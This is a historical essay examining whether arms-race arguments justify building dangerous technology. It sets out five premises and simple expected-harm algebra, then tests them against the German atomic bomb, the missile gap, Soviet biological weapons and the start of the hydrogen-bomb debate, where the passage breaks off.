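# Does an arms race justify building dangerous technology? The Cold War record and nuclear near-misses

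## The arms-race argument and its five premises

An arms-race argument is a case for building a dangerous technology because a rival will otherwise have it first, or have it alone. People have made such arguments about bombers, germ weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence, but the record is fullest for nuclear weapons. The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, largely out of fear that Germany was building one. During the Cold War, which lasted more than four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, each citing the other's arsenal as the reason. Historians can now compare much of what the builders believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing.

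### A letter and a memorandum

Refugee scientists first applied the argument to nuclear weapons in two documents, when the physics behind them was very new. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Each split also releases more neutrons, and if enough of those split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction that multiplies itself. In April 1939 a team in Paris published a measurement showing that there were enough. Ord explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that nobody could contain the news from then on.

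Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, took his worries to Albert Einstein. On 2 August 1939 Einstein, in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was now probable and that powerful bombs were "conceivable", though much less certain. He pictured one arriving by boat and destroying a port. He asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and help with money and equipment for the laboratories, and did not propose building a bomb. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he gave two pieces of thin evidence. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work.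 Alexander Sachs, an economist who had helped with the letter, delivered it on 11 October, according to the US National Archives' note on the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. The American programme stayed small for three years.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940 that about a pound of uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, would explode. Because the theory was public, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the same weapon, though also "quite possible" that nobody there had yet had the idea. They argued that no shelter would work on a large scale, so the best reply was a counter-threat with a similar bomb. Since separating the uranium would take months at the very least, they thought Britain should start at once, even if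 it never meant to attack with the bomb. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for British use because it would kill so many civilians.

The one-pound estimate of the critical mass was about thirty times too small. A 1994 note to the technical half of Frisch and Peierls's paper corrects the error in one of the inputs that caused this. Frisch and Peierls had warned that a larger critical mass would make the bomb harder to build, so the error made the bomb seem to them easier to build, and closer, than it was.

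The memorandum led the British government to set up a group codenamed MAUD. Its July 1941 report, as published by the Nuclear Museum, contains a broader version of the argument. The committee wrote that even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, the effort would not be wasted, because no nation would want to "risk being caught without" such a weapon. The committee also mentioned German interest in heavy water, a material useful in reactors. But the argument about being caught without the weapon applies to any rival in any year, and governments kept using it long after Hitler died.

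### The weapons and the dates

Strategists later used the term deterrence for what Frisch and Peierls called a counter-threat, which is preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would not accept. The weapons behind this threat changed a good deal. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was a fission bomb with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and one that the United States tested in 1954 was more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which cannot be recalled after launch, carries a warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour.

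Missiles made each side afraid of a first strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces before it could use them. Both built early-warning systems of radars and satellites to watch for launches. Both also considered launch on warning, which means firing missiles after those systems indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This protects the missiles from a first strike, but leaves leaders only a few minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

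The dates below for the bombs come from Ord, and those for the missile tests and the 1972 agreement come from Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1939 | News of fission spreads; Einstein signs the letter; war begins in Europe |
| 1942 | The American bomb programme gets top priority |
| 1945 | Germany surrenders in May; the United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August |
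| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a fission bomb |
| 1952 | The United States tests a fusion device; Britain tests a fission bomb |
| 1953–55 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that is partly fusion, then a true hydrogen bomb |
| 1957–58 | The Soviet Union, then the United States, makes a first successful ICBM test |
| 1960, 1964 | France and China become nuclear powers |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
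| 1972 | Washington and Moscow sign their first agreement limiting nuclear arms |
| 1987 | They agree to scrap their intermediate-range missiles |
| 1991 | They agree to cut long-range weapons; the Soviet Union dissolves |

### The premises

Set out in full, the reasoning of 1940 has five premises, and the later versions about hydrogen bombs and missiles share them.

1. The rival will build the technology whatever we do.
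2. The rival's having it first or alone would be very bad.
3. Our building it would prevent or reduce that harm.
4. The danger our building adds is smaller than the harm it averts.
5. No better course is open.

A little algebra shows how they fit together. Write $p$ for the chance that the rival gets the weapon if the builder holds back, and $p'$ for the chance if the builder goes ahead. Let $H$ be the harm to expect from a rival who has it alone, $H'$ the harm from a rival who has it when the builder does too, and $D$ the danger that comes with the builder's own weapon, through accident, theft or use. Going ahead beats holding back if

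$$pH > p'H' + D$$

Premise 1 implies that $p$ is high and that $p'$ is no higher. Premise 2 implies that $H$ is large, and premise 3 that $H'$ is much smaller. Premise 4 is roughly the inequality itself. Premise 5 implies that no third option is better than both.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the values here are invented: $H = 100$, $H' = 30$, $D = 5$, $p = 0.2$ and $p' = 0.3$. The expected harm is 20 from holding back and 14 from building. A one-in-five chance of a rival's bomb can therefore be enough to justify building, so the "will" in premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. The argument also depends on the words "whatever we do", which people tend to skip. If $p'$ rises to 0.5 because the builder's programme alarms the rival or leaks to it, the expected harm from building is also 20. The case for building then disappears, even though the threat from the rival if we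 hold back is unchanged.

Both halves of premise 1 ran into problems during the war. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942. A Nazi monopoly would still have been dreadful, and a counter-threat would still have been useful against one, but without a German bomb there could be no such monopoly. As for "whatever we do", Ord reports that signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. The effect was bigger on the Soviet Union, which the original argument had left out. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that an American bomb project existed, because the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals, and historians often estimate that spying on the American and British work then saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

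Premise 2 can fail even when the other country is certain to build. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, but both were American allies, so neither test was a harm that could have justified a crash programme to build one before them. The premise also depends on how long the rival would be the only country with the weapon. Three months alone would give it much less opportunity to exploit the weapon than ten years would, so proving that a ten-year monopoly would be terrible doesn't show much about a three-month lead.

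Premise 3 holds only if the builder's weapon can counter the rival's. Frisch and Peierls had no defence to offer, so their case depended entirely on deterrence, which does not work against an attacker who does not mind retaliation or whom nobody can identify. The *Franck Report* (1945), by a committee of Chicago bomb scientists under the physicist James Franck, raised a similar concern. It warned that an enemy could hide bombs in every major American city and explode them at the same time, and that retaliation might be poor compensation for millions of dead.

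The clearest test of premise 4 came in the summer of 1942. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the whole world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run a chance" of ending mankind. He accepted the first three premises in nearly their strongest form and would still have stopped. Further calculations then convinced Teller and the others that this was impossible. Ord is less comfortable with this conclusion than most people who retell the story, because wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations and the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. Twelve years later, knowing far more, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory miscalculated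 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which exploded with three times the predicted force.

Advocates most often leave premise 5 unstated. An agreement with Hitler was hardly possible in 1940, but there were options between a crash programme and doing nothing. Einstein's letter in effect recommended one of them, which was to fund the experiments, secure the ore, stay informed and decide later. Frisch and Peierls themselves listed what to look for in Germany, including uranium purchases and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the chemist who had invented the best separation method. By 1945, when the concern was a different rival, Franck's committee thought that states could ration uranium ore, or account for every pound of it, under international inspection.

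The argument also depends on who "we" are. A government can negotiate with its rival as well as race it, so premise 5 is hard for a government to satisfy. A firm cannot sign a treaty, and part of what it would lose if a competitor got there first is its own market, a loss that harms its shareholders but perhaps nobody else. (Ord expects companies to play a larger part in future technologies than they did in the bomb.) An individual scientist decides only whether to contribute their own work. Usually that changes $p$ and $p'$ very little, which is why scientists so often add that someone else would do the job anyway. But individuals did sometimes matter. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in 1941 to ask why nobody had answered the MAUD report, found that the head of the American programme had filed it away, and helped to start the campaign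 that led to a full-scale effort.

### Build it, build it first, build more, use it

An argument for having a weapon can easily become an argument for having it first. Frisch and Peierls needed Britain to have a bomb by about the time Germany did, and it mattered little to deterrence who finished first. Compton argued in the *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the United States must not let an enemy be first to put fission to military use. This makes speed the aim, which requires more money and leaves less time for checking. Once the American programme had top priority, its managers pursued every promising route to a bomb in parallel and spent over a hundred times as much in three years as their predecessors had in the previous three.

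"Build more" needs yet another argument. Franck and his colleagues thought American industry could not keep the country safe simply by outproducing everyone, because a rival who feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be more tempted to strike suddenly. Political scientists call this a security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that it arms in turn. The committee's forecasts were partly right. It expected other nations to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet test came after four. It said less about weapons that an enemy cannot find. Some additions to an arsenal, above all missile submarines, make a first strike hopeless and therefore less tempting. Whether more weapons bring safety thus depends heavily on which weapons they are, not just on how many each side has.

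Several of the builders saw that their reason for making the bomb did not justify using it. Franck's committee wrote that the "compelling reason" for making it so fast had been the fear that Germany could make one and would have no scruples about using it. They did not think this reason applied to Japan. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which had about seventy signatures in all, said more directly that the work had been justified by the danger of an atomic attack on America during the war, and that with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted". The petition never reached President Truman. The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), written by four physicists who favoured use, appealed to an obligation to save American lives in the war with Japan. That may be a good argument, but it is not an arms-race argument. A wish to impress the Soviets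 before the post-war settlement, which Ord lists among the less noble motives, comes closer. So, in a way, does a remark that Szilard attributed to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

### Justification, excuse and hindsight

Lawyers and moral philosophers distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone who justifies an act claims it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while someone who excuses it concedes it was wrong but asks for less blame because of, for example, pressure or ignorance. If all five premises are true, the arms-race argument is a justification. Philosophers disagree about a builder who reasonably believes a premise that is false. Some would call him justified because he did what his evidence supported. Others hold that only the facts can justify an act, and that good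 evidence for a false belief merely excuses it.

On either view, it matters how the decision looked ex ante, that is, given what the builder could have known at the time. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail. Nobody could have known that in August 1939, so his often-quoted regret doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable then. Frisch's defence does rely on what could be known at the time: Britain was at war, the idea was reasonably obvious, and German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord concludes that racing Germany was reasonable on the evidence of the day. Belfield calls the race a mistake, and thinks it plausible that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. They disagree less than it seems, because Ord is mostly judging the decision and Belfield is mostly judging its results.

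They still leave something to argue about, since people are also responsible for what they could have found out. The Allies spied little on the German programme until late in the war, which Ord finds puzzling given how much effort they put into sabotaging its supply of heavy water. People can also reconsider a decision to build at any time until the work is finished, as Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain, did. Rotblat (1985) recalled that he had wanted a bomb only to stop Germany from using one, and had never imagined using it even against the Germans. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had given up long before. He decided that his presence was "no longer justified" (quoted in the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*), and he resigned and went back to England, though nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

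## Races that were misjudged: the German bomb, the missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

Premise 1, that the rival will build the technology whatever we do, is partly a factual claim about another country, and it can be wrong in several ways. The rival may have no programme, may have one that will not finish in time, or may finish but build only a handful of weapons. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States made such mistakes twice, over the German atomic bomb and over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Both times, he says, able and well-meaning people backed a sprint (a crash programme that spends far more than normal to get a technology early) against a rival who was not sprinting, and the main effect was to get dangerous weapons built sooner. He adds two shorter examples, the American bomber build-up of the mid-1950s and the Soviet biological weapons programme.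 Most of his account is accurate, but some of his numbers are wrong, and declassified records show that the missile story is more complicated than he suggests.

### The German bomb

Germany had a nuclear programme worth worrying about in 1939. German officials held a secret meeting on fission that April, and the war office set up a secret project straight afterwards. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale attempt to build a bomb. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists who advised him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of the raw materials and workers it also needed for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms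 races'*, a more cautious version of the same argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions only the first two reasons.

The forecast of three to four years was accurate. The United States, whose factories were not being bombed, took just under three years from giving its programme top priority in September 1942 to destroying Hiroshima, and by then Germany had been out of the war for three months. Germany's reason for not building a bomb therefore applied to the United States too, at least for the war in Europe. The Americans went ahead largely because they feared a German bomb, and they began their full-scale effort about three months after Germany had decided not to attempt one.

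German physicists continued smaller-scale research, and Ord describes some serious mistakes they made. They measured the properties of graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They mostly arranged their uranium in layers, although a lattice works much better, and did not try a lattice until February 1945. It brought them close to a self-sustaining chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops overran them. The Americans had achieved one in December 1942. The Germans also seem never to have considered a bomb that used fast neutrons, the idea that had made Frisch and Peierls think a small bomb possible.

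The Allies learned most of this late. After the Normandy landings in June 1944, the United States sent agents ahead of its troops to find out how far the Germans had got. By that autumn, a British colleague could tell Joseph Rotblat that there was no German bomb to deter. Work at Los Alamos did not slow down, although one reader of Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists there had access to the same information.

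The Manhattan Project was enormous by then, but estimates of its size differ. Belfield puts peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP, while Ord in one place puts it at about a two-thousandth, or 0.05 percent. Belfield's figure is right. Ord also arrives at 0.4 percent for 1944 when he goes through the accounts, and Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives the same number, along with 1 percent of all federal spending. The two-thousandth looks like a slip, since at the 1944 rate the project spent that much in six and a half weeks. The totals differ only because they stop at different dates. Ord gives $1.83 billion up to August 1945, and Stine gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946.

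At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, or roughly one American worker in five hundred. Conditions were bad and workers kept leaving, so around 500,000 people worked on it in total. The programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending, and about two thirds of the money went on construction. The low cost helps the case for having started the project, because nine days' spending is a modest price for insurance against a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, but it does much less to justify the dangers that the bomb itself created.

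Spying on Germany in 1942 would have cost far less than either. To see what good information might be worth, go back to the invented figures used to illustrate the premises: a one-in-five chance that the rival builds if the builder holds back, a harm of 100 from a rival who has the weapon alone and 30 when both have it, and a danger of 5 from the builder's own weapon. The expected harm there was 14 from building and 20 from holding back. A builder who could find out beforehand whether holding back would leave the rival alone with the weapon would build only in the one case in five where it would, and the expected harm would fall to

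$$0.2 \times (30 + 5) = 7$$

That halves the harm. Learning of the German decision as it happened would have taken a source close to Speer, but even a rough answer in 1943 would have been more useful than a firm one in late 1944, when the plants were already built.

### Bombers, then missiles

The next mistake concerned bombers. Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence estimates gave the Soviet Union hundreds of long-range bombers, and over the same years the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93. (He adds that the M-4 could not reach the continental United States. Other Soviet weapons could: as late as September 1961, American analysts thought that bombers and submarine-launched missiles made up most of the Soviet ability to attack the country.)

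By 1957 the worry had moved to missiles. The Soviet Union made the first successful ICBM test in August of that year and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. On 7 November the Security Resources Panel, under H. Rowan Gaither, presented *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), better known as the Gaither Report, to the National Security Council. It had begun as a study of fallout shelters and civil defence, and according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its origins, more than ninety people took part. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* says the report found that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with 100 ICBMs "possibly by late" 1959, and that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, was vulnerable to surprise attack whenever it was not on alert.

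These two findings were frightening together because the United States relied on bombers to deter an attack. The bombers sat on a limited number of bases, so a first strike with enough missiles could destroy most of them on the ground and leave the country little means of retaliating. The Soviet Union could carry out such a strike or threaten one to get its way. The danger depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had, not on which side had more. By the panel's reasoning, a hundred might be enough to create it, but a handful would not.

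A month later CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) said that the Soviet ICBM had "an extremely high priority" and might already be on a crash basis. It predicted that Moscow would try to get a substantial force as rapidly as possible, and defined "substantial" as 500 missiles, a number the analysts admitted was arbitrary. They had good evidence that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM, because it had just flown one, but very little evidence about how many it had decided to build. A historical essay, CIA (1975), says that an "information gap of major proportions" was central to the dispute and closed only in late 1961. Until then analysts filled the gap with assumptions about what a hostile power with this ability would do.

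The services made different assumptions. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each forecast in 1960. The table compares those forecasts with the joint estimate of September 1961, from which only the Air Force dissented.

| | Missiles in mid-1961, forecast in 1960 | Launchers in 1961, estimated that September | Missiles in mid-1963, forecast in 1960 | Launchers in mid-1963, forecast in September 1961 |
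|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 200 | about 50 | 700 | about 250 |

Belfield mentions that officials sidelined dissenting opinions from the Army and Navy. Those services' estimates were the closest, but their figure for mid-1961 was still two to five times the one they accepted a year later.

### Four missiles, or ten to twenty-five launchers

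Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In a passage that Belfield quotes, he later wrote that the new estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four ICBMs", all at one site, Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. Belfield attributes this count to the National Intelligence Estimate of 7 June 1961, but neither the number nor the date matches the declassified documents.

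The June estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 operational launchers. A memorandum from that September, since published by the State Department, calls this "probably too high" and reports that views within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. On 21 September, the CIA and the other intelligence agencies cut the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at the United States, in a supplement that the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The supplement says that the evidence was inadequate to establish the number at Plesetsk, which might be "as few as two", though four or more was also possible.

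Ellsberg's figure of four may be close to the truth, since the low end of the range allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers. But the estimate did not give that figure, and the analysts could not have given an exact one, because they thought they had good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. On these figures, the American lead was 40 missiles against 10 to 25 launchers, or between 1.6 and 4 to one, which is smaller than Ellsberg's ten to one but still means there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour.

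The estimate also explains why the force was so small, and Belfield's account needs the most correction on this point. He writes that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. According to the State Department's text, the analysts thought that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first missiles while urgently developing a better one. The first missile was reliable but huge. Crews could not keep its fuel in the tank, it needed massive launch pads served by rail, and preparing a second salvo took about 16 hours. The analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and they expected numbers to start climbing in the second half of 1962. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. It is fair to call a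 race to build a large intercontinental force by 1960 an illusion, but the Soviet Union had not lost interest in such missiles.

Ellsberg drew a broader conclusion, that the low number of launchers "virtually demolished" the idea of a Soviet Union bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. The number gives his view some support, because Soviet missiles might have disarmed the United States only from 1959 to 1962, and a government determined to do that would have accepted clumsy missiles. But a government that preferred to wait for a better missile would also have built few launchers, so the count is weak evidence about longer-term Soviet aims.

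The head of Air Force intelligence gave a dissenting figure of about 50 launchers, and one of his four reasons was that "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He took Soviet behaviour as evidence of missiles, while others cited the missiles as the reason to fear Soviet behaviour. An argument made in both directions like this is very hard to disprove by counting missiles.

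News of the error spread quickly, at least in outline. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made clear in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap. Belfield argues that this humiliated Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, four days after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and that the Soviet Union responded with nuclear tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The humiliation is plausible, but the tests are weaker evidence of a reaction to the speech, because the September estimate already mentions a Soviet test series under way.

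The speech did not slow the American programme. The United States had about forty ICBMs when it learned that there was no gap. It went on to build roughly a thousand of a new type, the Minuteman, judging by the military writer John Gresham's remark that the 10,000 the head of Strategic Air Command was pressing for would have been ten times the eventual number. Nearly all of the American build-up therefore came after the belief that had prompted it had been disproved.

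The timing also limits how much the belief in a missile gap can have caused. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years. But his own timeline shows that an American ICBM failed a test flight in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test and before the Gaither panel reported. The scare can't have started the American programme, though it may well have made it larger and faster.

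### Soviet biological weapons

In the third case, the Soviet Union raced against an imagined American biological weapons programme. President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks and disbanded the programme. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme into what Belfield describes as the largest biological weapons programme in history.

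Belfield attributes this at least partly to two Soviet beliefs: that the Americans were ahead in fields such as genetics, and that they would cheat on the convention. The belief about genetics was reasonable, but it was a mistake to infer what the American government must be doing from what American scientists could do. The CIA made much the same mistake in 1957, when it inferred a force of 500 missiles from a successful test. The convention gave Soviet leaders no way to check. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that monitoring seemed less essential because some powerful countries thought germ weapons less effective than their other weapons. The chemical weapons treaty, which covers weapons that armies took more seriously on the battlefield, does have a monitoring system.

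Some accounts say that American counter-intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. If so, the United States helped to create the suspicion that its renunciation of biological weapons should have ended. It is uncertain how much weight Soviet leaders gave any such reports. They hardly needed them to suspect the United States, because a government that was planning to cheat on a treaty without inspections could easily imagine the other side doing the same.

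The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. For two decades, then, the Soviet Union raced against a country that had publicly quit. This is the clearest failure of premise 1 in the group, because there was no longer an American programme to race against. It also shows the limits of Belfield's advice to find out whether you are really in a race. Nixon had announced that the American programme was over, but Soviet leaders did not believe him. Inspections might have given them a reason to trust the announcement.

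### How much the cases prove

Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. One reader wrote that it suffers from hindsight. Nobody knew in 1939 or 1957 how things would turn out, and the sensible response to uncertainty about a dangerous enemy is to weigh the possible outcomes, including a Nazi government that becomes the first and only power with the bomb. Belfield largely accepts this. He calls the atomic scientists "arguably right, ex ante", and the Bulletin's version of the essay says they were surely right to lead the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. His remaining criticism is that both build-ups continued after accurate information arrived, in 1944 about the German bomb and in 1961 about the missile gap.

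That reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his own rule that nobody should back a sprint without being "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting. The more dangerous the builder's own weapon is, the more confident the builder needs to be. Suppose the harms are still 100 and 30 and, for simplicity, that building does not change what the rival does. If the builder's weapon adds a danger of 5, it is worth building once the chance of a rival programme passes 5/70, or about 7 percent. If it adds a danger of 40, the chance must pass 40/70, or about 57 percent. So Belfield's rule makes sense for a technology that could do nearly as much damage in the builder's hands as in the rival's. For the bomb in 1942, with Hitler as the rival, most people would set the threshold much lower.

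The other objection is that Belfield picked races that turned out to be mistaken, so his cases can't show how often races are mistaken. He mentions counterexamples but doesn't let them affect his conclusions. In one, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. According to Ord, by 1944 the head of the Soviet programme was reviewing some 3,000 pages of documents supplied by spies, and uranium seized in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. A forecast based only on Soviet science and industry would have missed both the spying and the seized uranium. The hydrogen bomb is another counterexample, because the Soviet Union really was building one.

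Within a few years, the same agencies were also underestimating the Soviet missile build-up. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, an official history, says that American forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By 1 October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified assessment hosted by The Black Vault. A policymaker who had learned from 1961 to discount warnings about Soviet missiles would have been wrong for most of the following decade. Even in 1961 the agencies had not been wrong about every type of missile. The September document that slashed the ICBM figure left their estimate of shorter-range missiles essentially unchanged, because the new evidence supported it.

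(The history's wording also bears on the "whatever we do" half of premise 1. If Soviet leaders were trying to match American deployments, then some of those 1,527 launchers were a response to the Minutemen. But the 1961 estimate had them wanting several hundred in any case, so American restraint would probably have meant a smaller Soviet force rather than none.)

Belfield replied to the point about selection that he never meant to show a general pattern. He wanted a memorable story that would prompt people to check whether a race is real before they speed up, and the essay succeeds at that. He suggests reasons why overestimates might be more common, such as paranoia, caution, and the money that goes to people who describe large threats, but he agrees that the question is open. Nobody seems to have tried to answer it by listing every suspected technology race over some period and counting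 the errors in each direction.

### Why the false beliefs lasted

Belfield argues that people went on believing in the gaps mainly because of secrecy, which limited who could check the claims and made them more impressive to those who were let in. When the National Security Council discussed the Gaither Report, John McCloy, an eminent outside adviser on it, said he had never been to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command and had to take the word of others that it was vulnerable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Minutes in the ICAAD collection show that officials later agreed that publishing the report's timetable would be dangerous because of the effect on allies and other countries. The government was still refusing to release the report in October 1972, and agreed the following January only after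 The New York Times appealed.

The report contained less secret information than this suggests. In a memorandum that the State Department has published, an official compared the report with testimony he and his colleagues had given to a Senate subcommittee in November 1957. He found almost nothing significant in it about Soviet capabilities that the senators had not already heard. Ellsberg later blamed his security clearances for his mistake. He and his colleagues thought they knew more than the generals, Congress or the public, but the estimate their clearances let them see was a bad one.

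Not everyone in the government was credulous. According to other minutes in the ICAAD collection, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, rightly asked the National Security Council whether the panel's conclusion about 1959–60 was valid. But the government had no good way to answer him at the time, so Soviet secrecy probably mattered more than American secrecy. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the September 1961 estimate notes that Soviet propaganda had carefully built up an image of great ICBM strength. The boasting may have helped to deter an attack while the Soviet Union was weak, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build missiles.

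Money pushed in the same direction. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest Soviet figures in every forecast in the table, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest in 1960. This does not prove that anyone was dishonest, because the evidence in 1960 was thin enough to make several assumptions defensible, and people tend to find the convenient ones convincing. The missile gap was also useful to politicians. Belfield thinks it is still unclear whether Kennedy believed in it or simply used it to attack the Republicans in the 1960 election.

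At RAND the pressure was more personal. Ellsberg describes working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, among people who felt they were literally trying to save the world. He and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join the generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. Someone who has arranged his life around a threat will not easily accept new photographs as evidence that it does not exist.

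### Why the programmes outlived their reasons

Even when governments gave up the mistaken belief, they usually continued the programmes, partly for defensible reasons. Just over half of the Manhattan Project's wartime spending came in 1944, and most of the money went on plants that were of little use until they were finished. By the time the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb, completing one would cost much less than starting from scratch. Even a planner who rightly ignored the money already spent might therefore have continued, for the sake of the war with Japan or the peace after it. But these were new reasons, and someone should have argued for them as openly as for the original one.

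Hardly anyone was in a position to do so. Stine reports that the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding while remaining uninformed about it. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944, about $148 million, was less than a tenth of the final cost. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, because they feared others would follow him.

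In September 1961 the analysts withdrew their claim that the Soviet Union already had a large missile force, but in the same document they forecast that the force would grow. The American missile programme therefore had a new justification almost as soon as it lost the old one. The forecast was right about the direction, but it meant that nobody had to ask whether the programme was still the right size. The Soviet biological programme faced even less challenge, since no Soviet citizen could criticise it in public and the convention provided for no inspections. Replying to a reader, Belfield describes how such a programme creates an establishment with jobs, budgets and lobbying power, whose members protect it by shaping what the country's leaders think they need. That establishment grew under Brezhnev, while in the United States, where Nixon had disbanded the biological programme, much less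 of one remained to lobby for its return.

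## The hydrogen bomb: a rival who was building it too

President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950 because he believed that the Soviet Union could build one, and he was right. Soviet physicists had been studying the weapon since 1946, with spies supplying American research, and they tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American one. This time the rival was building the weapon too, which makes the hydrogen bomb the best case for the arms-race argument in the nuclear record. Leading scientists had answered that argument in writing before the government decided.

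### What the advisers recommended

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency in charge of American bombs. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, proposed an intensive effort to build the "Super", as physicists then called the hydrogen bomb. At his request, the commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme.

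In the same report, they called for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb in which a little fusion fuel makes the explosion more efficient. They objected only to the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a large mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing one within five years. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, but once one did, designers could make the bomb as big as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap.

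Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex saying that nobody should ever produce a Super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. By their estimate it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The second range is lower because the distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the energy $Y$, so the area $A$ grows more slowly than the energy:

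$$A \propto Y^{2/3}$$

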